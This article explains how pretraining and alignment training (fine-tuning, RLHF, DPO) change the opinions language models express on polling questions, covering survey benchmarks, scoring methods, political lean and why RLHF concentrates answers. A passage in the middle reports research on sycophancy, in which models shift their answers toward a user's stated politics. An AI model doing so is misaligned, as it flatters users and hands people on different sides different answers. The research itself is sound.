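# How pretraining and alignment training shift the opinions language models represent

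## What are base and aligned models, and how is a model's opinion measured?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers first train the model to continue text from the web, books and other sources. This is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. They then train the base model to answer questions and follow instructions, which is called alignment training. Companies often release the resulting aligned model under the label "instruct" or "chat". Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on aligned models.

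The base and aligned versions of a model answer the same survey question differently. The aligned version tends to spread its answers over fewer options, and its answers are closer to those of some populations than others. In open conversation, it also more often takes no side. Researchers study these shifts mostly with questions from public opinion polls, because polls come with a record of how thousands of people answered. The interest is partly practical. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) points out that a subjective question has no correct answer to train toward, so any reply, even a refusal, conveys a position and may influence the person who asked.

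### One question through the stages of training

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) illustrates such a shift with the question "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" In this illustration, the base model answers neutrally, while the finished model supports immigration. Each stage of training changes the answer differently.

During pretraining, a model receives the beginning of a document, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters to make the words that actually came next more probable. The immigration question appears in party manifestos, forum arguments and school debating handouts, and the model learns to continue each in its own style. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, compare the resulting base model to an author who can write many characters. A base model therefore has no settled answer. If the question follows the opening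 of a restrictionist manifesto, the likely continuation opposes immigration, while an interview with a refugee lawyer would make a continuation that favours immigration more likely.

Base models are no longer trained only on found text, though. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model family whose intermediate checkpoints (copies saved during training) are all public. The models are pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on another 100 billion in a phase called midtraining. The developers deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the midtraining data to prepare the models for later stages. Comparing such a base model with its aligned version may understate the effect of assistant-style text, because the base model has already been trained on some of it.

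Alignment training begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People, or another model, write answers to example prompts, and training makes those answers more probable, token by token. This works the same way as pretraining, but on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used about 13,000 prompts at this stage to build InstructGPT, an early assistant model from OpenAI. The model learns to answer as the examples do, whether an example answer to the immigration question sets out considerations on each side or argues for open borders. Examples can also have an effect without mentioning immigration. Ouyang and colleagues saw instruction-following carry over to kinds of task that were very rare in their data, and a way of handling contested questions could plausibly carry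 over too.

Judging answers is often easier than writing them, so the next stage, preference optimisation, works from comparisons. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The SFT model produces several answers to a prompt and raters rank them; the raters of InstructGPT, about forty contractors, saw between four and nine at a time. Suppose answer A to the immigration question weighs both sides, answer B calls for closed borders, and most raters prefer A. Developers then fit a second network, the reward model, which gives every answer a single score r. They choose its parameters so that the difference between two scores predicts the raters' choice:

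probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores predict a coin toss. A lead of two points for A predicts that raters will choose it 88% of the time.

The language model now writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The reward model replaces the raters at this stage, so no person reads the immigration answers. A penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the SFT model keeps it from producing kinds of text for which the reward model's scores mean little. This training fits the model to what Ouyang and colleagues call "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their raters and researchers. Those raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Contested questions were a small part of what they judged. They ticked a box when an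 answer "expresses opinion", but ordinary customer prompts produced too few such answers to show a statistically significant difference between the models.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same pairs of answers to train the language model directly, without a separate reward model (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*). Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against a frozen reference copy, normally the SFT model. Pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round have more influence on training. For the immigration pair, DPO pushes the model in the same direction as RLHF, toward the answer that weighs both sides. In theory the two methods share an optimum, and the form of that optimum affects how varied the answers remain.

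Many developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. "Post-training" means all training after pretraining, including this stage. An opinion question about immigration has no checkable answer, so it plays little direct part in this stage, but the stage changes the same parameters that produce the model's answer to it.

### What an opinion is in a model

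In this research, an opinion is a pattern in a model's answers, so measuring it doesn't depend on whether the model believes anything. Bhatia and colleagues, for example, define a model's value on a topic as the average probabilities that its replies support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. Ouyang and colleagues write that they cannot infer a model's beliefs, and Santurkar and colleagues state in a footnote that they do not regard language models as having opinions of their own. Marks and colleagues think it is risky to ascribe beliefs to the network but sensible to ascribe them to the Assistant, the character whose lines an aligned model produces.

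Most of the survey work describes a model's views with an opinion distribution, the share of probability the model puts on each option of a question. When 40% of a public picks an option, different people pick the others, whereas a model that puts 40% on an option would give that answer in four replies out of ten, using the same parameters for every reply.

Most of the human distributions come from two sets of questions. Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, with answers for the US public and for 60 demographic groups. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) presents GlobalOpinionQA, which contains 2,556 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey, with answers by country. Pollsters designed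 these questions for people, and Durmus and colleagues warn that it is uncertain how far the questions measure the same thing in a model.

### Three ways to read an opinion

The method that takes the least compute reads the probabilities of the answer letters. The researcher writes the question, lists the options as A, B, C and D, ends the prompt with the word "Answer", and looks up the probability the model assigns to each letter as the next token. If the four letters get 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%, dividing each by their total of 50% gives an opinion distribution of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. Santurkar and colleagues use this method and handle the option of refusing to answer separately. One pass through the model yields the whole distribution, with no sampling noise. However, the division discards the other 50% of the probability, which an aligned model may assign to the first word of a refusal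 or to a pleasantry such as "Sure".

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, put 414 OpinionQA questions to six aligned models and compared each model's most probable answer letter with the choice in its written reply. The two disagreed in up to 66% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 chat model, and in 13% for the largest under the same instructions. Refusals explained much of the gap, but not all of it. The prompt could also shift the letters. When it contained a dummy example that ended in "Answer: C", the largest Llama 2 model had C as its most probable letter about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly. These models date from 2023 and early 2024, and the trend with size suggests that the mismatch is smaller in stronger models, but researchers can't check this from the letters alone.

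The letter labelling an answer also affects how often a model chooses it. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) put 25 questions from the US census bureau's American Community Survey to 43 models and found that all favoured the option labelled A, the small ones most strongly. Reversing the two answers to the question about the respondent's sex could make GPT-2, an early base model, seem to represent a mostly female population. Researchers usually correct for this by asking every question with the options in many different orders and averaging the results.

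A second method, sampling, is to ask the model the same question fifty or a hundred times, with some randomness in the choice of each token, and count the answers. This measures what a user would receive, but the estimates are imprecise. With a hundred samples, the estimate for an option whose true share is 10% has a standard error of three percentage points. Aligned models' answers often vary little. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o answer questions as various described people, fifty times for each pairing of a person with a question. In 57% of the pairings, all fifty answers were identical.

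The third method lets the model write freely and then classifies the text as supporting, opposing or neutral on the topic. Bhatia and colleagues collect five replies to each of 550 questions and have GPT-4o label them. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the labels and agreed with 92%. Free text comes closest to how people use assistants, and it lets the model qualify its answer or decline, which a forced choice between listed options does not. But the result also depends on the labeller. GPT-4o is itself an aligned model, and where it draws the line between a neutral reply and a mildly supportive one affects the data. Sorting free text into a survey's own options seems harder than labelling stance, since Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, found that their judge model matched a human annotator in 74% of cases.

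Researchers sometimes ask a model what percentage of the public would choose each option. This tests the model's knowledge of public opinion. An aligned model can describe a divided public quite accurately and still give the same answer every time someone asks it the question directly.

### Why base models need different prompts

An aligned model responds to a bare question as a request, whereas a base model continues it as if it were the start of a document. Given a survey question, a base model may well produce another survey question. *Look at the Text* (2024) says that such text was too hard to interpret, and gives this as a reason why researchers measured early base models' opinions by the probabilities they assigned to the answer options.

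To get a base model to answer in words, a researcher has to write a document that an answer would naturally continue. Bhatia and colleagues add "Response:" after the question. Grief-Albert and colleagues put the question in an interview transcript that breaks off where the participant is about to speak. To get a Democrat's answer, they include an earlier exchange in which the participant says they are a Democrat. They instruct the aligned versions to simulate a survey participant. Even with the transcript, they could match only 79% to 87% of the base models' replies to one of the survey's options, depending on the model.

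Researchers therefore rarely give the base and aligned versions of a model the same prompt, so part of any difference between their answers may come from the prompt's wording. Developers of the strongest models also do not release the base versions, as Grief-Albert and colleagues note, so direct evidence from before and after alignment comes mainly from smaller, open models.

### Scoring the match with a public

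With two distributions in hand, one from people and one from a model, a study needs a number for how close they are. Santurkar and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance. Picture the model's probability as earth heaped on the options in their order, from "a great deal" to "not at all". The distance is the least work that turns the model's heaps into the public's, where work means the amount of earth times the number of options it travels. To compute it, add up the shares from the first option onward for each distribution, take the absolute gap between the two running totals at every option but the last, and sum the gaps. On a question with N options the distance is at most N − 1, which gives the alignment score:

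alignment = average over questions of [1 − Wasserstein distance / (N − 1)]

A score of 1 means a perfect match, and a score of 0 means that on every question the people's answers are all at one end of the scale and the model's are all at the other. Santurkar and colleagues call the score "representativeness" when the model is not given a persona.

On a question with four ordered options, the public's answers might split 40/30/20/10 percent, a base model's 25/25/25/25 and an aligned model's 97/1/1/1. The distance between a model and the public is the sum of the gaps between their running totals. The public's running totals are 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90. The base model's are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, so the gaps are 0.15, 0.20 and 0.15, and the distance is 0.50. The aligned model's are 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, so the gaps are 0.57, 0.28 and 0.09, and the distance is 0.94.

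| | Shares on the four options | Wasserstein distance | Alignment score | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 25/25/25/25 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| Aligned model | 97/1/1/1 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

The base model scores clearly higher even though it favours none of the options, while the aligned model puts nearly all its probability on the public's most common answer. This happens because the score rewards spreading probability across the options as well as favouring the answers the public favours. A drop after alignment training can therefore mean that the model has moved to another position, or only that its answers have stopped varying, and the score alone can't show which. The aligned row is plausible. When Durmus and colleagues asked an aligned model from Anthropic to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it put a probability of 1.35% on the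 economy, which 41.2% of Americans chose.

The base model's 0.83 is also questionable, because its uniform answers would score the same with a public of the opposite leaning (10/20/30/40). The aligned model would score 0.35 with that public. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that roughly this happens in practice. Once they averaged over the order of the options, base models answered almost uniformly, and the groups that the models seemed to represent best were simply those whose own answers were closest to uniform. That study measured the probabilities of the option letters. Grief-Albert and colleagues used free-text answers instead and found base models closer to the human answers than a uniform guess in 20 of 21 comparisons by Wasserstein distance, so some of the uniformity probably comes from measuring letter probabilities.

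The last column of the table shows total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' shares for each option. It ignores the order of the options. If everyone in a public answers "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" and one that always answers "not at all" are both at the maximum total variation distance of 1, but their alignment scores are 0.67 and 0. Ignoring order does not matter when the options are unordered, so *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) uses total variation for those questions and a normalised Wasserstein distance for ordered ones. GlobalOpinionQA uses 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, which also ignores order, so a score of 0.7 on GlobalOpinionQA does not mean the same degree of agreement as a score of 0.7 on OpinionQA.

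## What did the first comparisons on opinion surveys find?

Santurkar and colleagues put the OpinionQA questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Four were base models: OpenAI's ada and davinci, and AI21's j1-grande and j1-jumbo. The other five had gone through some form of alignment training: AI21's j1-grande-v2-beta, and four OpenAI models whose names begin with "text-". The nine models range from 350 million to 178 billion parameters. All are long out of date, but later researchers have followed this study in asking whose answers a model comes closest to when nobody tells it whom to speak for, and whether alignment training changes that.

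Alignment training seemed to change the opinions the models represented a good deal. The base models' opinions were closest to those of moderates, people on low incomes, and Protestants and Roman Catholics. The opinions of OpenAI's aligned models were closest to those of liberals, people with high incomes and degrees, and the non-religious. The table gives representativeness scores for OpenAI's largest base model in the study, davinci, and its newest aligned model, text-davinci-003.

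| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (aligned) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |
| Less than high school | 0.801 | 0.684 | −0.117 |
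| Postgraduate | 0.775 | 0.716 | −0.059 |

Every difference is negative, meaning the aligned model is further than the base model from all nine groups, including liberals. It moved away from liberals less than from conservatives, so its shift toward liberals is only relative.

Some of the gaps between groups are also tiny. Davinci's scores for liberals and for the very conservative differ by 0.002, too little to say that it leans either way. The gap for text-davinci-003 is real but modest, at 0.060. On a question with four options, matching the very conservative would require moving an extra 18% of the model's probability by one option, compared with matching liberals.

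Not all of OpenAI's aligned models leaned toward liberals, either. The smallest, text-ada-001, scored highest with conservatives (0.707), though moderates were only 0.001 behind. The oldest large one, text-davinci-001, scored about the same with moderates (0.716) and liberals (0.715). The lean is clear only in text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, neither of which descends directly from davinci. OpenAI built text-davinci-002 on another model, code-davinci-002, and then improved it to make text-davinci-003. Santurkar and colleagues did not survey code-davinci-002, so the comparison in the table is partly between two lines of models, not just between one model before and after alignment training.

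AI21's aligned model behaved like a base model. It was closest to moderates (0.804) and to people earning under $30,000 (0.813), and its scores stayed near 0.8, while those of OpenAI's aligned models were mostly near 0.7. The type of alignment training may explain part of this difference, since AI21 tuned its model mainly to follow instructions without examples. It can't explain all of it, because text-davinci-001 had only supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers and also scored near 0.7. The content of the training answers might matter more. Santurkar and colleagues point out that the groups closest to OpenAI's models resemble the contractors OpenAI hired for InstructGPT, but they warn that the data behind the commercial models are not public. They also warn that j1-grande, AI21's supposed base model, may have had some instruction tuning.

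### Less like the public as a whole

On these questions, OpenAI's aligned models were less like the American public than the base models were, even though alignment training is meant to bring models closer to what people want. When Santurkar and colleagues shuffled the answer options, the base model davinci scored 0.804 for overall representativeness and the aligned model text-davinci-003 scored 0.682. The four base models and AI21's aligned model scored between 0.801 and 0.814, while OpenAI's four aligned models scored between 0.656 and 0.710. Each of the 60 demographic groups was closer to the general public than any model was. Most models agreed with the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change.

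Much of the drop comes from text-davinci-003's certainty. It typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, whereas people disagree even within one party. To check whether the model at least picked each group's most common answer, Santurkar and colleagues shifted nearly all of each group's distribution onto that answer and compared again. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003 came close to the adjusted distributions for liberals and moderates. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. The model often gives the answer most liberals give, but leaves out the liberals who disagree. Comparing only majority answers would therefore make it seem to represent Democrats very well.

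The lean also varied by topic. Santurkar and colleagues calculated how often the group closest to a model overall was also the closest on a single topic. This was 57.5% of the time for text-davinci-003 and 56% to 62% for the base models. Even text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 gave answers closer to those of conservatives on religion. Although "liberal" fairly describes the average over many questions, it is a poor guide to how a model will answer any particular one.

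### Asking a model to speak for a group

To test whether a prompt could repair the mismatch, Santurkar and colleagues chose 500 questions that divide Americans and asked each model to answer as a member of one of 22 groups. They tried three prompts: an earlier survey answer that identifies the group, a short self-description in free text, and an instruction to pretend to be, say, a Democrat. For each question, they kept whichever of the three results was closest to the group's real answers.

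Steering generally improved all the models except ada, but usually by a similar amount for every group, so the groups a model already represented best stayed ahead. With steering, text-davinci-003 scored 0.773 for liberals and 0.748 for conservatives. The most even-handed model, text-davinci-002, still scored higher for liberals (0.824) than for conservatives (0.798).

Even these modest gains may be overstated, because keeping the best of three attempts on every question raises the score of any model whose answers vary between prompts, whether or not it has identified the group it is meant to represent. The comparison between models is more reliable because all of them had the same advantage, and davinci scored higher than text-davinci-003 for all 22 groups. Later persona studies use more detailed descriptions and written answers, and Grief-Albert and colleagues also consider base models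 the better starting point for simulating respondents in text.

### Stated views, and agreement with the user

Shortly before the OpinionQA study, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) used a language model to write test questions for *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, many of which ask whether the model being tested agrees with a contentious statement. They compared Anthropic models of different sizes and with different amounts of RLHF, and found that more RLHF led to stronger political views, for instance on gun rights and immigration. Santurkar and colleagues, summarising this work and a similar study of ChatGPT, describe the views as left-leaning and pro-environmental.

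A third kind of test tentatively points in the same direction. *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023) compared the weight that models, liberals and conservatives give to different moral concerns. It suggests that the pretraining data may have leaned slightly conservative, and that reinforcement learning possibly corrected this in OpenAI's DaVinci3.

The tests show the same direction of lean but measure different things. An agree-or-disagree test records which side a model takes, and text-davinci-003 looks very liberal on such a test. OpinionQA compares whole distributions of answers, and the same model represents liberals less well than davinci does by that measure. Both results are correct, but the first is probably more useful for predicting what users will hear, while a researcher who wants to use the model in place of a sample of voters needs the second.

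Perez and colleagues also tested whether a model adapts its answers to the person asking. In these prompts, a user introduces themselves, for example as a liberal or a conservative, and then asks a question on which people reasonably differ. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to pick the answer the user would favour. Larger models were more sycophantic. The tendency was already strong in the base model, and RLHF did not remove it.

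Other model families gave different evidence about where the tendency comes from. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) reported similar tests on Google's PaLM models, using questions about philosophy, politics and research on language processing. Agreement with the user rose by 19.8% between the models with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters, and by a further 10.0% up to 540 billion. Instruction tuning increased agreement at every size. The paper suggests that models learn to go along with a user's opinions as well as their instructions because instruction data contain nothing to distinguish the two. OpenAI's base models hardly agreed with the user at any size, but text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 did. The tendency therefore grows with size in two of the three families, and it is unclear how much alignment training adds to it.

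A representativeness score from these surveys describes a model's opinions only when the prompt contains no information about the user. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 more recent aligned models on 450 policy dilemmas. The models' positions shifted when the user argued for one side, and also when the prompt gave only the user's political type. Models that shifted a lot in one case did not necessarily do so in the other. A model with a single OpinionQA score may therefore give different opinions to a conservative and a liberal who both mention their politics. The study included no base models, so it can't show which stage of training causes these shifts.

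### Do base models answer at random?

The main objection to the survey results comes from Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who argue that base models answer almost uniformly and so only seem to match the most evenly divided groups. They measured evenness by normalised entropy. For a question with k options to which the model gives probabilities p₁ to pₖ, this is

normalised entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₖ log pₖ) / log k

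The score is 1 when all options are equally probable and 0 when the model is certain of one. Among people, it varies greatly between questions. Americans split almost evenly between male and female, but nearly all answer "no" when asked whether they have given birth in the past 12 months. When results were averaged over different orders of the options, the base models scored close to 1 on every question.

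In the Pew surveys, the most evenly divided groups by income, ideology and religion are people on low incomes, moderates, and Protestants and Catholics, the same groups that Santurkar and colleagues found closest to the base models. The least evenly divided groups by age and marital status are people over 65 and the widowed, both of which Santurkar and colleagues identified as poorly represented by every model. On this account, the pattern comes from differences between the groups and provides almost no evidence about the models or the people who wrote their pretraining text.

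Two details in the OpinionQA results fit this explanation. Ada, by far the smallest base model at 350 million parameters, had the highest overall score on shuffled options. It more likely did so by spreading its probability most evenly across the options than by predicting Americans' opinions best. The base models also put between 13% and 21% of their probability on the option "Refused", which about 1.5% of the survey's respondents chose. Choosing at random among five options would put 20% there.

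Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated the analysis on the Pew questions and on the international surveys behind GlobalOpinionQA, and the models they ran were again closer to a uniform guess than to any demographic group or country. Their finding therefore doesn't rest only on the census questions, where an even split may be the only sensible answer because a model has no sex and has never given birth. A stronger objection is that base models do beat a uniform guess when researchers let them answer in text. This supports the idea that base models carry information about opinion, but not the 2023 ranking of groups, which rests on the probabilities of answer letters.

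The objection is much weaker for aligned models. Their normalised entropy varied far more between questions, so they were responding to the content. Their answers still did not resemble the census much. Even GPT-4's answers, which came closest, were nearer to the census than to a uniform guess on only 6 of the 25 questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues write that the liberal shift in OpenAI's models "could be an artifact of systematic biases", such as a preference for certain letters or positions. On the Pew questions, three large aligned Llama models at first broke the rule that the most evenly divided groups score highest, but averaging over answer orders removed the exceptions. Dominguez-Olmedo's team did not run OpenAI's models on those questions because it would have cost too much, so their explanation of OpenAI's shift is a conjecture.

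Santurkar and colleagues' check with shuffled options partly tests whether the order of the options produced the lean. If it did, shuffling should shrink the lean. The table shows each model's score for liberals minus its score for the very conservative, so a positive number means the model is closer to liberals.

| Model | Survey's own order | Shuffled order |
|---|---|---|
| j1-grande (base) | −0.019 | −0.012 |
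| j1-grande-v2-beta (aligned) | +0.010 | −0.022 |
| davinci (base) | +0.002 | −0.010 |
| text-davinci-001 (aligned) | +0.018 | +0.044 |
| text-davinci-002 (aligned) | +0.033 | +0.055 |
| text-davinci-003 (aligned) | +0.060 | +0.069 |

In OpenAI's three large aligned models, shuffling the answer options made the liberal lean bigger. Evenly spread answers can't explain the lean either. The base models spread their answers evenly, and with shuffled options they scored slightly higher with the very conservative than with liberals. The test is not perfect, because Santurkar and colleagues used one random order per question rather than averaging over many. Still, it is hard to see how a leftover bias toward the letter A could favour liberals across nearly 1,500 shuffled questions.

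AI21's model seemed to have moved slightly toward liberals compared with j1-grande when the answer options were in the survey's own order, but this shift disappeared when the options were shuffled. Because of such order effects, leans of one or two hundredths in a single ordering are too small to rely on.

The drop in overall representativeness also persists after shuffling, but the objection affects how to interpret it. The score is higher when answers are evenly spread, which probably accounts for much of davinci's 0.804. The drop to 0.682 is good evidence that text-davinci-003 concentrates its answers on fewer options. It only weakly supports the claim that alignment training destroyed an accurate representation of American opinion, because the base model's choice of answer letters may never have reflected that opinion.

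### Changes of wording

Survey researchers know that the way a question is put affects people's answers. People tend to agree with statements, for example, and they react differently to "forbid" than to "not allow". Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, used such effects to compare base and aligned models. They made 2,578 pairs of questions, each with an original from the same Pew surveys and a changed version. Some changes were of kinds that sway people, such as replacing a neutral question with one that begins "Wouldn't you agree". Others were typos and scrambled letters, which people mostly ignore. Nine models, including the Llama 2 base models and their RLHF-trained chat versions, answered both questions in each pair 50 times.

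No model reproduced the human pattern across all the changes, and every model reacted to typos. The RLHF versions reacted less than the base models to the changes that sway people, especially leading questions and the choice between "forbid" and "not allow", but more to typos. Typos or scrambled letters had a significant effect on both versions of a model in 29 settings. The effect was larger for the RLHF version in 23 of them, and it was 81% larger on average.

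Models' weaker reactions to "Wouldn't you agree" don't necessarily contradict the sycophancy results. A leading question only implies the expected answer, whereas the prompt in a sycophancy test states who the user is or what they think. A model may react weakly to an implied answer and still shift towards a stated view.

The typo result is a bigger problem for comparisons of models before and after alignment training. If the aligned version is more sensitive to features of a prompt that should not matter, part of the measured difference can depend on formatting details. Santurkar and colleagues added instructions before the question and found the same broad trends, so this sensitivity probably does not overturn their results. Still, a small difference measured with a single prompt is weak evidence. A high representativeness score also does not show that a model can stand in for respondents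 more generally, since Tjuatja and colleagues found that how well a model matched human opinion did not indicate how well it reproduced human reactions to wording.

### Newer models on the same questions

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, tested GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, on 1,506 OpinionQA questions as a baseline for experiments on further training. It scored 0.717 with liberals, 0.660 with conservatives and 0.688 with the public overall. These scores are close to those of text-davinci-003, despite more than two years of changes in OpenAI's models and methods, so the liberal lean and low overall score were not limited to one early model.

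Their comparison does not include GPT-4.1's base version, so it repeats the finding about where an aligned model stands but does not show how far alignment training moved it. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) did start from newer base models, which they trained on Pew answers from two groups in controlled proportions. On the questions covered in training, the finished models favoured the majority group by more than its share of the data.

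## Why do a model's answers become less varied?

Other companies' models soon gave near-certain answers like those of text-davinci-003. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) put GlobalOpinionQA questions to base and aligned models from three families. They measured how close each came to distributional pluralism, their term for a model giving each answer as often as a chosen population does. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon distance between the models' answers and those of Americans, so a smaller number means a closer match.

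| Family | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.38 | 0.41 (Alpaca), 0.52 (Tulu) |
| Llama 2, 7B | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2, 13B | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Gemma, 7B | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

The models' answers also moved further from Japanese and German answers. The one exception was a personality questionnaire, where the aligned GPT-3 model was closer to people than the base model was, but the researchers could not confirm that the aligned model was built from that base model. The entropy of the answers also fell. This result is more reliable than the distances, because base models do well on distance partly by spreading their answers evenly. Alpaca and Tulu both started from LLaMA, yet Alpaca's answers moved 0.03 further from Americans' answers and Tulu's moved 0.14 further, so the size of the effect depends on what the alignment training consists of.

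Sorensen and colleagues suggest that a model's answers become less varied because preference optimisation has a different optimum from pretraining. Pretraining penalises a model for departing from the proportions in its training text. If 60% of the people who answer a question online say yes, the model's loss is lowest when it gives yes a probability of 60%.

### How 60% becomes 99%

Write π(y) for the probability that the trained model gives to an answer y, π_ref(y) for that of the reference model (normally the SFT model), r(y) for the reward and β for the strength of RLHF's penalty for moving away from the reference model. Training then maximises the average, over the model's own answers, of

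r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

At the best possible π, moving a sliver of probability from one answer to another cannot raise this average. That is only true if the expression above has the same value for every answer. (Otherwise it would pay to move probability towards the answers where it is higher.) Setting it equal to a constant and solving for π gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

RLHF and DPO share this optimum in theory. With only two answers, the formula means that the odds after training equal the odds before training multiplied by exp(reward gap / β).

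Suppose the reference model supports a policy in 60% of its answers and opposes it in 40%. Raters who compare a supporting answer with an opposing one prefer the supporting answer 60% of the time. The reward model turns that preference into a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Before training, the odds of support are 1.5 to 1. With β = 1, they become 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, so support rises to 69%. With β = 0.1, the reward gap is multiplied by ten and the odds become 1.5 × 1.5¹⁰, or about 86 to 1. Support then rises to 99%, even though raters preferred the supporting answer only 60% of the time.

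The optimisation is working correctly here. The reward model has accurately recorded the raters' disagreement as a small gap in reward, but maximising reward favours the slightly better answer every time unless the penalty prevents it. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that, in the limiting case of no penalty, a preference of 51% to 49% is enough for the model to always give the majority's answer. The raters' 60% preference for the supporting answers need not reflect agreement with the policy. The result would be the same if they preferred those answers for being clearer or more polite.

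Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested the direction of the effect. They trained models on everyday dilemmas that set one cultural value against another, such as individualism against collectivism, and always rewarded the same side. That side became more dominant in the models' ordinary answers with longer training and with a weaker penalty. This fits the formula, but the raters were mostly unanimous by design, so the results are less informative about how far real training amplifies a 60–40 split. Real training also usually stops before the optimum, which leaves more variety than the formula predicts.

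### What the reference model adds

Even with β = 1, 69% of the model's answers in the example express support, though only 60% of raters preferred it. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the reference model, whose own leaning compounds the raters'. The result matches the raters' split only if β is 1 and the reference model starts evenly split. They stress that the distortion would remain even if the reward model represented human preferences perfectly.

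In the extreme case, called preference collapse, the model virtually disregards minority preferences. For example, a reference model might give one answer 99% of the time and another 1% of the time. If raters prefer the second answer 60 to 40, training with β = 1 raises its probability from 1% to only 1.5%. Here even the majority's preferred answer stays rare, because the reference model almost never gave it before this training.

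Xiao and colleagues tested whether such lopsided starting points occur by generating pairs of answers with Llama-2-7B and with OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta. In most pairs, the reference model assigned nearly all of the pair's combined probability to one answer, while the reward model's preferences were much more moderate. They suspect that length is responsible, since every extra word multiplies in another probability below 1, which makes a long answer far less probable than a short one. This weakens the result as evidence about opinions, because a model can support a policy in millions of wordings, and its support is the sum of their probabilities. A model that mostly supports the policy may still assign a far lower probability to one long supporting text than to one short opposing text.

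They replace the penalty with a bonus for varied answers, chosen so that a fully optimized model would reproduce the raters' proportions exactly. When applied to all answers, the bonus made OPT-1.3B produce gibberish, because it also rewards meaningless strings of words, which the reward model scores unreliably. Limiting the bonus to answers that are reasonably probable under the reference model worked better. This cut the divergence between the language model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. The standard objective therefore accounts for part of the mismatch, but a good deal remained after they changed it.

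### Raters' liking for familiar text

If two answers earn exactly the same reward, the formula leaves their proportions alone. A question on which raters were truly indifferent should therefore keep its variety. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters are rarely indifferent in this sense, because people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. They call this typicality bias, and they model it by adding a term to the reward:

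r(y) = true quality of y + α log π_ref(y)

Here the base model's probability is used to measure how conventional a text is. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum raises π_ref to the power γ = 1 + α/β. If α is above zero, γ is greater than 1, so common answers become more common and rare ones rarer, even among answers of equal quality.

*Verbalized Sampling* estimates α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, raters found the more probable response more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 when one base model was used to measure probability and 0.65 with another. In the running example, suppose that raters have no preference for either side. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, γ is 6.7, and a 60–40 split in the reference model still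 becomes 94–6.

That figure is only an illustration. The estimate uses average probabilities per token, but the formula requires the probability of the whole answer. Equally correct answers can also differ in quality. A well-organised one may be both more probable and more helpful, in which case α partly measures good judgment. And a writer can express an unusual view in conventional wording, so a preference for such wording need not favour common opinions. The bias probably exists, but we can't tell from HelpSteer how strongly it affects the positions a model takes.

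### Narrowing by example answers alone

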